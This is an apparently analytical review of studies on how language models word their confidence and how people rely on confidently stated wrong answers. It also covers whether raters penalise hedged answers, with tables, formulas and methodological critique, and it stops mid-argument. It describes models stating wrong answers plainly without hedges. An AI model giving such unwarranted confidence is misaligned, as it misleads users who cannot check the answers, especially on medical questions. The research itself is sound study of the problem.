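These results measure the numbers that models put in a data field when prompted, not how confidently they word their answers. A model that writes 0.7 in that field might state the same answer without hedging in a chat. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies in which a model wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of a number, because they had no rule for scoring them. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that models failed to match words expressing certainty or doubt consistently to their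 confidence, even in short English answers to closed questions.

### Errors that carry no hedge

Users see the wording a model produces when nobody has asked about confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) coded this wording in five open-weight models (models anyone can download), including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. In May 2026 they gave the models 142 factual questions and told them to answer "accurately and concisely". The word "concisely" may have led the models to hedge less.

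Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, with a range from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2% of all wrong answers contained an assertive phrase such as "definitely". The other unhedged answers were plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "likely", and the raters coded both kinds in the same category.

These models usually state their confident errors plainly, without phrases like "I'm certain." Readers treat plain statements almost exactly like statements strengthened with such phrases, so counting the phrases would miss nearly all of the errors that readers take as confident.

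Hedges appeared in 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. But hedges were too rare to help much. Using the wording to predict errors gave an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question again with its subject removed, so that a question naming Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?". The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time, and 52% of the answers they did give were wrong. Although the models had to guess the missing subject, they hedged only 27% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones. Only 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed.

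The published rates imply that about 35% of unhedged answers to the complete questions were wrong. Everyday questions would probably produce fewer errors, because the set included 34 questions from a test built around common misconceptions and 14 that referred to answer options the models weren't given.

The hedge counts are also less certain than they look. The two raters at first agreed only moderately about the wording (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again, they agreed on all 359 answers they had both coded. Independent judgments about hedging rarely agree that well, so the second scores may not have been independent. The conclusion that most errors lacked a hedge would hold even if a fair number of answers were miscoded, but the small differences between conditions might not.

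### Multiplying reliance by error

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou studied both language models' overconfidence and people's reliance on it in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They first measured how often GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models used strengtheners (expressions of certainty) with wrong answers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each model answered 7,494 MMLU questions three times in every language. The prompt included ten example answers, five with an expression of certainty and five with an expression of uncertainty. Three speakers of each language rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases, and classifiers trained on their ratings classified the Llama answers.

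Rathi and colleagues then recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Every participant judged 30 geography questions in each language in the one-shot Marvin format, which shows only the opening of a reply. Five of the 30 openings were strengtheners, five were weakeners, 15 were in between and five were plain. They left Mandarin out of this part because the models had produced almost no Mandarin hedges to test.

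They define overreliance risk as the share of strengthened answers that people rely on, multiplied by the share that are wrong:

$$\text{overreliance risk}=P(\text{rely}\mid\text{strengthener})\times P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{strengthener})$$

The expected share of GPT-4o's strengthened answers that are wrong and that people accept anyway is 7.5% in English (66.34% × 11.26%) and 11.7% in Japanese (78.91% × 14.85%).

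| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengthened answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Strengthened answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 70B | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

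The highest risks in the table come more from the models' low accuracy than from their wording. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 23% of the German questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing among four options, so its answers were likely to be wrong almost regardless of the phrasing.

The prompt may also have weakened the link between wording and accuracy. It paired expressions with example answers at random, so one example correctly named Poland as the country that the Molotov-Ribbentrop pact exposed to invasion, but called this only "a possibility". A model that learned from these examples would have varied its markers regardless of how likely it was to be right. Both Llama models were about equally accurate with either kind of marker, while GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with strengtheners.

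Multiplying the two rates assumes that people are equally likely to rely on a strengthened answer whether it is right or wrong. An exact calculation needs the reliance rate for wrong answers alone, which an experiment without complete answers can't measure. In real use, people recognise some errors, which would lower the risk.

People may recognise fewer confidently worded wrong answers than one would hope. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some participants bare advice of the form "The correct answer is: A" on tricky questions about physics, probability and logic. True advice was no more persuasive than false advice. People tend to get these questions wrong unaided (average accuracy was 47% in a preliminary test), so the assumption that they can't tell true advice from false looks reasonable for difficult questions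 but doubtful for easy ones.

The formula also leaves out plain statements, which the bilingual participants relied on even more than strengthened ones. Multiplying the 35% error rate of unhedged answers in Sadi and colleagues' study by the 86% reliance on plain statements in the first Marvin experiment gives a rough figure of about 30% for plain statements. This figure combines different questions, models and people, so it isn't comparable to GPT-4o's 7.5%, but it is large enough to suggest that a measure limited to strengtheners misses much of the problem.

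### Why more hedging in Japanese did not lower the risk

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, which fits how linguists describe the two languages. Of the phrases it used to signal how certain it was, 59% expressed uncertainty in Japanese, compared with only about 4% in English. One might expect this hedging to make Japanese readers less likely to rely on wrong answers.

But the bilingual participants relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese than in English, including the hedges. Rathi and colleagues' explanation is that readers discount a hedge in a language where hedging is routine. This is plausible given one of GPT-4o's most common Japanese weakeners, "da to omou", roughly "I think it is". People attach it to all sorts of ordinary opinions, so readers learn little from it about any particular answer. The French equivalent, "je pense que c'est", counted as a moderate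 marker.

That explains why a Japanese hedge protects readers less, but it can't explain the 11.7%, because the formula leaves out hedged answers. The risk in Japanese is 1.57 times the risk in English, because the reliance rate is 1.19 times as high and the error rate is 1.32 times as high. GPT-4o's errors therefore account for more of the difference than readers' reliance does.

Accounting for how often strengtheners occur could reverse the order of English and Japanese. Strengtheners made up 42% of GPT-4o's English markers, so strongly worded wrong answers that people accept would be 42% × 7.5%, or about 3.1%, of all marked English answers. The Japanese figure would be lower if strengtheners made up less than about 27% of its markers. Hedges made up 59% of the Japanese markers, which leaves 41% for strengtheners and moderate phrases combined. A full comparison would also have to include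 the hedged and moderately worded wrong answers that people accept.

The English and Japanese error rates may also not be comparable. GPT-4o followed the format and produced a marker in only 29% of its English replies, compared with 77% of its Japanese ones, and the researchers discarded the rest. If it tended to add markers when answering particular kinds of English questions, the two error rates describe different sets of questions. This problem does not affect the finding that people relied more on Japanese markers, because the same people read both languages.

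### After five confident mistakes

Zhou and colleagues used the 50-round version of the Marvin game to study what happens after people learn they relied on a wrong answer, which a single choice can't show. They ran it in three settings. Marvin gave complete answers, half of them wrong, and people got feedback after every round.

In the calibrated setting, strengtheners always came with right answers and weakeners with wrong ones. Participants learned to go by these markers, relying on 94% of the strengthened answers in the early rounds and 99% after round 20. Overall, they made the right choice 97% of the time.

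In the overconfident setting, Marvin gave five confidently worded wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Each named the country's largest city other than the capital, such as Luganville for Vanuatu. Participants accepted these errors 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds, Marvin's wording was perfectly calibrated again, but participants made the right choice only 86% of the time. In the underconfident setting, where Marvin hedged five right answers, participants made the right choice 98% of the time in the later rounds.

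The first 20 rounds allow a rough check on the assumption behind overreliance risk. Participants accepted 81% of all strengthened answers, and about two thirds of those answers were right. This implies that they accepted about 85% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones. People may therefore have noticed a few errors, even with obscure capitals, and a calculation using the 81% would slightly overstate the risk.

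In the later rounds, every strengthened answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong, so the drop to 86% can't have come from people relying on confident errors. Participants could go wrong only by looking up a strengthened answer or relying on a hedged one. They relied on hedged answers 9% of the time in this setting. If that rate held in the later rounds, most of the lost accuracy came from underreliance, meaning that participants refused good answers. The game doesn't test whether this caution would also have helped them reject confident errors more often.

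Under the game's scoring, relying on Marvin's next strengthened answer was still the better choice, because ten of the first 15 or so had been right. Outside the game, a person who has watched an adviser be certain and wrong five times might sensibly start checking, especially if an error would be worse than spending a few minutes searching.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the result as lasting damage to people's understanding of the system, but a study with 25 people per setting can only suggest this. They also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which may hide part of the effect, because the low scorers in the overconfident setting would include the people most misled by the false confidence. The 86% average could mean that everyone was slightly confused or that a few people gave up on Marvin, which would be different findings. For example, if five of the 20 remaining people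 gave up on Marvin and looked everything up, they would score 50%, and the other 15 could score 98%, giving the same 86% average.

### Bets on a percentage

A larger experiment from the previous year expressed confidence in numbers instead of words. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents of real money on their judgment, and then learned the result. The questions were about invented facts because some participants had looked up the answers to real ones.

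On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. After ten normal questions, 30 participants saw five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, and another 40 saw five right answers with 10% to 40% confidence. The remaining 45 questions were normal for both groups. A control group of 39 saw only normal questions.

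People who had seen the confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Compared with their own earlier bets, they bet 1.4 cents less after the errors. Right answers given with low confidence reduced bets much less. This result agrees with the Marvin game, and the participants had money at stake.

Overconfident and underconfident answers differed less in their effect on earnings. After the five odd questions, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, the group that had seen underconfident answers earned 4.2 cents, and the group that had seen confident errors earned 4.0 cents. Both kinds of miscalibration reduced earnings by roughly a fifth, so the claim that overconfidence does far more lasting damage rests mainly on how people bet.

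Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors between one and nine. A single error lowered bets by half a cent, which could be due to chance. The drop was 0.8 cents after three errors, 1.4 after five, 1.2 after seven and 0.9 after nine, so it did not grow beyond five errors.

People also relearned how to read the percentages before they were willing to bet as much on them. After question 40, those who had seen five errors judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, close to the control group's 92%, but still bet 5.3 cents against 6.8. Elsewhere the paper gives a much wider gap in judgment for the same two groups, 78% against 89%, so the effect on judgment is less certain than the effect on bets. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets also fell in the other subject, by about half as much.

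The five errors may have been unusually noticeable, because the AI's stated confidence could reach 100% on them but never exceeded 85% on normal questions. Someone who had just seen a wrong answer given with 95% confidence had never seen a correct one given with that much. A chatbot that writes all its answers in the same plain style gives users no such reason for suspicion.

### Errors that nobody points out

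In both games, participants learned of every mistake within seconds. Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters in four preregistered experiments. In the first, 123 students discussed five questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants could form an opinion of the model during the first four conversations, and the fifth tested how far they would follow it.

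When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. Hearing four false arguments in a row did not make these participants measurably more wary.

These experiments varied the model's record rather than its wording, and participants heard arguments as well as an answer, so the percentages can't be compared directly with reliance on "I'm certain". But they suggest when the caution seen in the two betting and points games would appear elsewhere. Someone who runs a model's code sees when it fails and can learn to distrust the confident tone, but someone who asks about a historical date or a drug interaction usually gets no such correction. Jones and colleagues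 found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so users who never check may keep relying on the model as much as they did at first.

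## Does a hedge stop people from relying on a wrong answer?

A hedge may be the only warning a reader gets about an error that nobody points out. In the Marvin games, people relied on only about one in ten hedged answers, but they saw little besides the hedge. A real assistant usually follows "I'm not sure" with a fluent paragraph and some links, and people who read all of that accept hedged answers far more often.

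### Hedges on medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative test, a preregistered experiment from September 2023. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw responses from a fictional search engine called "AI system A", and a fourth group worked without it. The responses came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose questions so that four of its answers were right and four wrong. Everyone could also search the web, and the three groups with the system could open the links in its responses.

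One group saw only plain answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, the researchers replaced that opening with a hedge in half of the responses. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each response stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

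| Group | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the model and made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same directions, but these were not statistically significant.

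People without the system did best and took less time per question (1.6 minutes, compared with 2.1 in the plain group). They based 93% of their answers on their own web searches, compared with 19% in the plain group. The system's answers therefore mostly replaced searches that would have served people better. A system that was right more than half the time would compare more favourably.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. Agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedging groups. Agreement with the hedged answer fell more in the impersonal group, from 84.7% to 70.9%, which was a significant drop. In the first-person group it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

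### Wrong answers and right answers

Agreeing with the system is harmful only when it is wrong, so the researchers also split the results by whether its answer was right. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The table shows how often people answered correctly in each case.

| What people saw | When the system was wrong | When the system was right |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 64.7% | 77.9% |
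| Plain answers only | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answer | 32.8% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 48.0% | 83.1% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so people who answered correctly when the system was wrong must have rejected its answer. The plain group accepted 67% of the system's wrong answers. People without the system gave those same wrong answers 35% of the time, so seeing the system's answer raised the error rate by about 32 percentage points. A hedge could be expected to prevent at most that increase.

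Hedges reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers but didn't prevent it. People accepted 48% of the wrong answers with a first-person hedge and 52% of those with an impersonal one. Compared with the plain group, the two hedges removed roughly 60% and 47% of the increase, respectively. These reductions are approximate because they are calculated from separately fitted statistical models with wide margins of error.

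One reason is that most hedges did not lead people to search the web. People said they had based 34% of their answers on their own web search after a first-person hedge, compared with 23% when there was no hedge. They spent about 11 seconds longer on answers with a first-person hedge and 23 seconds longer on those with an impersonal one. In the three groups that used the system, people said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

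People also differed in what they thought a hedge meant. Just over half of those who saw hedges (102 of 186) thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question. A few thought its makers wanted to avoid liability, or that it added a caveat to every medical answer. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check the answer that follows.

### Do the other answers look safer?

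Hedging some answers could backfire if readers take the lack of a hedge on others as a sign that they are reliable. Sadi and colleagues found hedges on only about 25% of models' wrong answers. If each hedge lowers acceptance by 8 to 15 points, as in the table above, hedging a quarter of the wrong answers lowers their average acceptance by 2 to 4 points. A rise of only about 3 to 5 points in acceptance of the unhedged wrong answers would cancel that benefit.

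In the medical experiment, the groups that saw hedges on some answers did not accept more of the unhedged wrong answers. The impersonal group accepted 67% of them, the same as the plain group, and the first-person group accepted only 56%. Both hedging groups accepted unhedged right answers somewhat more often than the plain group. This could mean that unhedged answers looked safer to them, but then they should have accepted more of the wrong ones too. Kim and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, so they may be due to chance.

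First-person hedges may have made people more careful with unhedged answers too. The first-person group answered 73.6% of questions correctly when the system's answer was unhedged and 75.7% when it was hedged, compared with 63.9% in the plain group. Most of the group's advantage was therefore present even when the answer had no hedge.

A plausible explanation is that "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the system as a whole, while "it's not clear" makes them doubt only the answer to that question. Participants' explanations fit this. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, which more often cited conflicting sources or a hard question. But the people in the first-person group may just have been more careful. The researchers excluded 252 of the 656 completed responses for poor quality, which could have made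 the groups differ despite random assignment.

This result applies to hedges that people have no reason to learn from. If hedges usually marked wrong answers, readers would be right to trust unhedged answers more, which could make unhedged errors more persuasive.

### The cost of hedging right answers

Hedges also made people reject some right answers, which is underreliance. A first-person hedge lowered accuracy on the system's right answers by 3.0 points (from 92.2% to 89.2%), and an impersonal hedge lowered it by 11.7 (from 94.8% to 83.1%). Whether hedging helps overall depends on how often the system is wrong and on which answers it hedges. The change in people's accuracy is

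$$\Delta = p\,h_w\,g-(1-p)\,h_r\,c$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $h_w$ and $h_r$ are the shares of wrong and right answers with a hedge, $g$ is the gain in accuracy from hedging a wrong answer, and $c$ is the loss from hedging a right one.

If the system hedges right and wrong answers equally often, $h_w = h_r$, and hedging raises accuracy only when $p$ is above $c/(g+c)$. Using the measured effects, this threshold is 3.0/(8.4 + 3.0), or 26%, for first-person hedges and 43% for impersonal ones. The experiment's system was wrong half the time, which is above both thresholds. If a system were wrong 10% of the time and hedged every answer, people's accuracy would fall by about 2 points with first-person hedges and about 9 points with impersonal ones.

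Hedges do better when they are more common on wrong answers. In Sadi and colleagues' study, models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. With those rates, the threshold falls to 14% for first-person hedges and 25% for impersonal ones. All these thresholds are rough, because they depend on a few percentages from eight questions and on the assumption that uninformative and fairly informative hedges affect readers equally.

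They also treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. This makes sense for a yes-or-no test, where rejecting a right answer means giving a wrong one. Outside the experiment, someone who doubts a right answer often just spends a few minutes checking it, while someone who accepts a wrong answer about a medicine's dose may be harmed. If accepting a wrong answer were ten times as bad as doubting a right one, the 26% threshold would fall to about 3%. The case for hedging is therefore much stronger for medical answers than for film trivia.

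Another drawback is that people may stop using the system. The first-person group was less willing to use it again than the plain and impersonal groups were. They rated it about as capable and honest as the other groups did, so their reluctance seems to come from finding it less useful.

People can trust a hedging model less and still keep talking to it, at least within one conversation. In *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025; roughly, "The dual effects of expressing uncertainty in human-computer interaction"), 547 people discussed a controversial scientific topic with a language model. Highly uncertain statements lowered their trust in the information and its source, but conversations containing them were longer and had more turns. The study attributes the extra turns to a stronger motivation to seek information. Some people may also have kept asking because they hadn't yet got an answer they could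 use.

### Matching the wording to internal confidence

Kim and colleagues' random hedges measure how people respond to a hedge, but a useful hedge has to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tested a simple way to do this using the model's internal confidence $p$ and two thresholds, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

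For GPT-3.5, answers with an internal confidence below 0.65 got the "not sure" wording, those between 0.65 and 0.75 got "somewhat sure", and those above 0.75 got "sure". The middle band is so narrow that the rule is close to a choice between "sure" and "not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues tested this rule using data from the experiment in which people had seen all three wordings regardless of accuracy, rather than by building a system that followed it. They kept only the probability estimates for which the wording happened to match the rule. The table compares those estimates with the ones that other participants gave after reading default explanations.

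| Model | Calibration error, default wording | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, default wording | AUC, matched wording | AUC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o (mini) | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.781 |

Both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. Matched wording, which used only three possible phrasings, closed about two thirds of the gap in AUC between people and the model for GPT-3.5, half of it for gpt-4o-mini and a third for PaLM2.

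Some of the improvement comes from how the researchers chose the thresholds. For each model, they picked the pair with the best combination of AUC and calibration error on the same data they then reported. When they instead averaged over every pair they tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203. Slightly more than half of the improvement therefore remains without any selection, even though the average includes some poor thresholds.

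The re-analysis could also underestimate the effect of matched wording, because its participants had no chance to learn that the wording was informative. In the Marvin game where the wording was always accurate, people learned to follow it almost perfectly. However, Marvin's wording separated right from wrong answers far better than any real model's internal confidence does.

### Why doubt does not supply a better answer

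Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants got better at recognising which of the model's answers were likely to be wrong, but they still didn't know the right ones.

Suppose a question has four options and the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject and picks one of them at random has a 20% chance of being right. Switching at random improves the reader's odds only if the model's answer has less than a 25% chance of being right. The model picks the option to which it gives the highest probability, which must be at least 25% when there are four options. If its internal confidence is reasonably well calibrated, even its most doubtful answer is the best guess available to someone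 with no other information.

The participants had some knowledge. When they rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, compared with about 20% for a random pick from the other options. But the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases.

A warning is more useful when people have another way to find the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and people who worked without the system correctly answered 65% of the questions it got wrong. Steyvers and colleagues told participants to answer the multiple-choice questions using their own knowledge and the model's response. Neither experiment combined hedges that track accuracy with a chance to look things up, the combination most likely to improve people's answers. In many real decisions, people can also wait or ask someone else.

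*U-Lens* (2026) aims to flag uncertainty in a long response and help people find the uncertain parts, judge how serious the uncertainty is and decide what to do about it.

People can also act on a hedge if they know enough to judge the answer themselves. This may help explain a result in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), a study in which 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing words from clues, with simulated advice from a language model. The advice was worded with low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate.

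Players can't use a constant level of uncertainty to tell which suggestions are good, so the improvement in performance must have another cause. Perhaps a moderate hedge encouraged players to consider the advice and still use their own judgment, which is easier with everyday words than with medical facts. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty but put accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks. Their result doesn't support giving every factual answer a medium hedge, since readers couldn't then tell the doubtful answers from the rest.

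### Doubt about a word, an argument or a whole answer

A hedge at the start of a long response doesn't tell the reader which part is doubtful. Marking each doubtful part separately does, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) suggests that it can also make people more accepting of a response. In the experiment, 192 people, 48 in each of four groups, received eight difficult medical questions with responses from gpt-4o-mini, half of them wrong. All four groups saw the same responses, but three also saw an uncertainty display in numbers and graphics.

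The first display was a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The second was a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The third coloured individual words red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
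| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Marking individual words significantly raised agreement with the answers, but none of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 52% to 57% in one of the paper's two sets of estimates and from 47% to 58% in the other. Agreement with right answers also rose, from about 82% to 88%, so marking words seems to have made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

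A word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. If a model could equally well write "illness" or "disease", each word gets a lower probability even when the claim is not in doubt. A false statement can also be made up entirely of predictable words. When a response had only a few dark patches, readers may have concluded that the rest was reliable. The hedges in the 2023 experiment did not clearly have that effect. Some participants found the colours useful for deciding what to check, while others found them distracting.

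The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group with no display, and clicked on fewer links. They also reported less confidence in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. If so, a detailed account of a model's uncertainty can reduce the checking that a hedge is meant to encourage.

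This experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word display was a heat map of the model's token probabilities, while the other two were a bar and a diagram of percentages that the model stated when prompted. The researchers also left the uncertainty estimates uncorrected, to reflect what current systems would show. These estimates are often overconfident, and better ones might have helped people more. The rise in agreement is one borderline result among many comparisons, so it needs repeating.

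People in the group with no display accepted about half of the model's wrong answers, while the plain group in the 2023 experiment accepted two thirds. They also said they had used their own web searches for about half of their answers, compared with a fifth in 2023. Many said they checked because they knew AI systems make mistakes, and some had caught an error before. The comparison is loose, because nearly all of the newer participants had a degree and the web search was built into the page where they answered. But it is consistent with people having become more careful since 2023, and a hedge adds less for readers who already check.

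## Do raters mark hedged answers down?

Raters may score confident answers higher because they prefer the confident wording or because they notice fewer of the errors. The first problem calls for different instructions, and the second for more time, expertise or an answer key.

### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how many errors raters notice. They had five language models from 2023 write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. They varied the tone with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two other versions of the instruction were for simple and complex language, and a baseline version didn't mention tone. The models produced 1,500 outputs in total.

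Three separate groups of crowdworkers then judged the outputs. One group marked whether each output contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual errors. The second gave each output an overall quality score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The third rated how assertive and complex each output was. The tone instructions might also have changed how many errors the models really made, so the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers left refusals out of the comparison.

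| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers underreported factual errors whatever the tone, but most of all in assertive outputs. The share of outputs in which they reported factual errors fell by more than two thirds from the uncertain to the authoritative outputs, while the researchers' share doubled. The gap between the two groups grew from 5.4 to 22.3 percentage points. Crowdworkers also missed more of the places where an assertive output misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed a fact in the article. The complexity of the language hardly changed how often they reported factual errors.

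The researchers' percentages correspond to only 6 errors in 48 uncertain outputs, 12 in 59 baseline outputs and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the apparent doubling of real errors could be chance. There is better evidence that the gap grew, by about 17 points, though a rough calculation gives that figure a standard error of about 8 points. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own ratings as not strictly unbiased.

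Raters may have checked very little in any condition, so assertive wording may not have made them check less. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes reading two outputs and checking both for seven kinds of error. With so little time, many of them probably judged by how the text sounded.

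Another result from the same paper supports this. In an earlier round, the researchers sometimes showed raters a response to a different request. Raters marked these responses as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't make them less true and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgment of each error. Raters may then mark a cautious answer that makes a poor impression for factual errors it doesn't contain. The published rates can't rule this out, because they don't show whether crowdworkers and researchers flagged the same outputs. Raters may therefore seem better at detecting errors in uncertain answers partly because they dislike those answers.

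### Higher scores for assertive answers

The group that scored overall quality rated the uncertain outputs lowest and the assertive ones slightly above the baseline. Across outputs, rated assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68.

Missed errors probably explain little of this. In the earlier round, Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression to see how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. If a factual error lowers the score only a little even when raters notice it, overlooking one can't raise the score much.

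But the correlation doesn't show that raters rewarded the wording either. The researchers point out that causation could run the other way, with good answers seeming more assertive. Raters also scored assertiveness under the label "Persuasiveness", judging how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. A persuasive answer usually has good content as well as a firm tone, so the two ratings would correlate even among people who didn't care about tone.

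The uncertain outputs were often worse in substance too. For example, Cohere's model Command 52B was asked how to make sloe gin, a liqueur made by steeping sloe berries in gin. When told to sound authoritative, it gave a recipe. When told to sound uncertain, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin, offered to explain ordinary gin instead, and then suggested a recipe website. A sensible rater would score the second answer lower. The uncertain outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer what a 2023 model writes when told to sound sure, but not how much of that preference is due to the hedges.

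### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

Zhou and colleagues examined raters' choices in four public sets of comparisons from real training data, including Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and of web-based answers. They counted how often the chosen and rejected texts contained an epistemic marker.

| Marker | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
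| Weakener (hedge) | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

In 10,000 comparisons, hedges would appear in 502 rejected texts and 447 chosen ones, so a text with a hedge was rejected about 53% of the time. That figure would have been 50% if raters ignored hedges and hedged texts were as good as the rest. Texts with a strengthener were rejected 52% of the time. Both differences from 50% are statistically significant but small, and the one for hedges is barely larger than the one for strengtheners.

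Raters did not favour strengtheners, although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty. The direct comparisons fit that conclusion better than the overall counts do, because only they clearly separate hedges from strengtheners.

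A marker also doesn't always express doubt about an answer. In a summary of a post, "I'm not sure" may report the poster's own doubts. One of the four sets has "synthetic" in its name, which suggests some of its preferences may not come from human raters. Either problem would make a real bias harder to see.

### Are hedged answers simply worse?

Raters should prefer better answers, and a hedge may be a sign of a worse one. In Sadi and colleagues' study, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Suppose a rater compares one of each. The rater picks the right answer when only one is right, tosses a coin otherwise, and pays no attention to wording. The unhedged answer then wins with probability

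$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.64-0.40)=0.62$$

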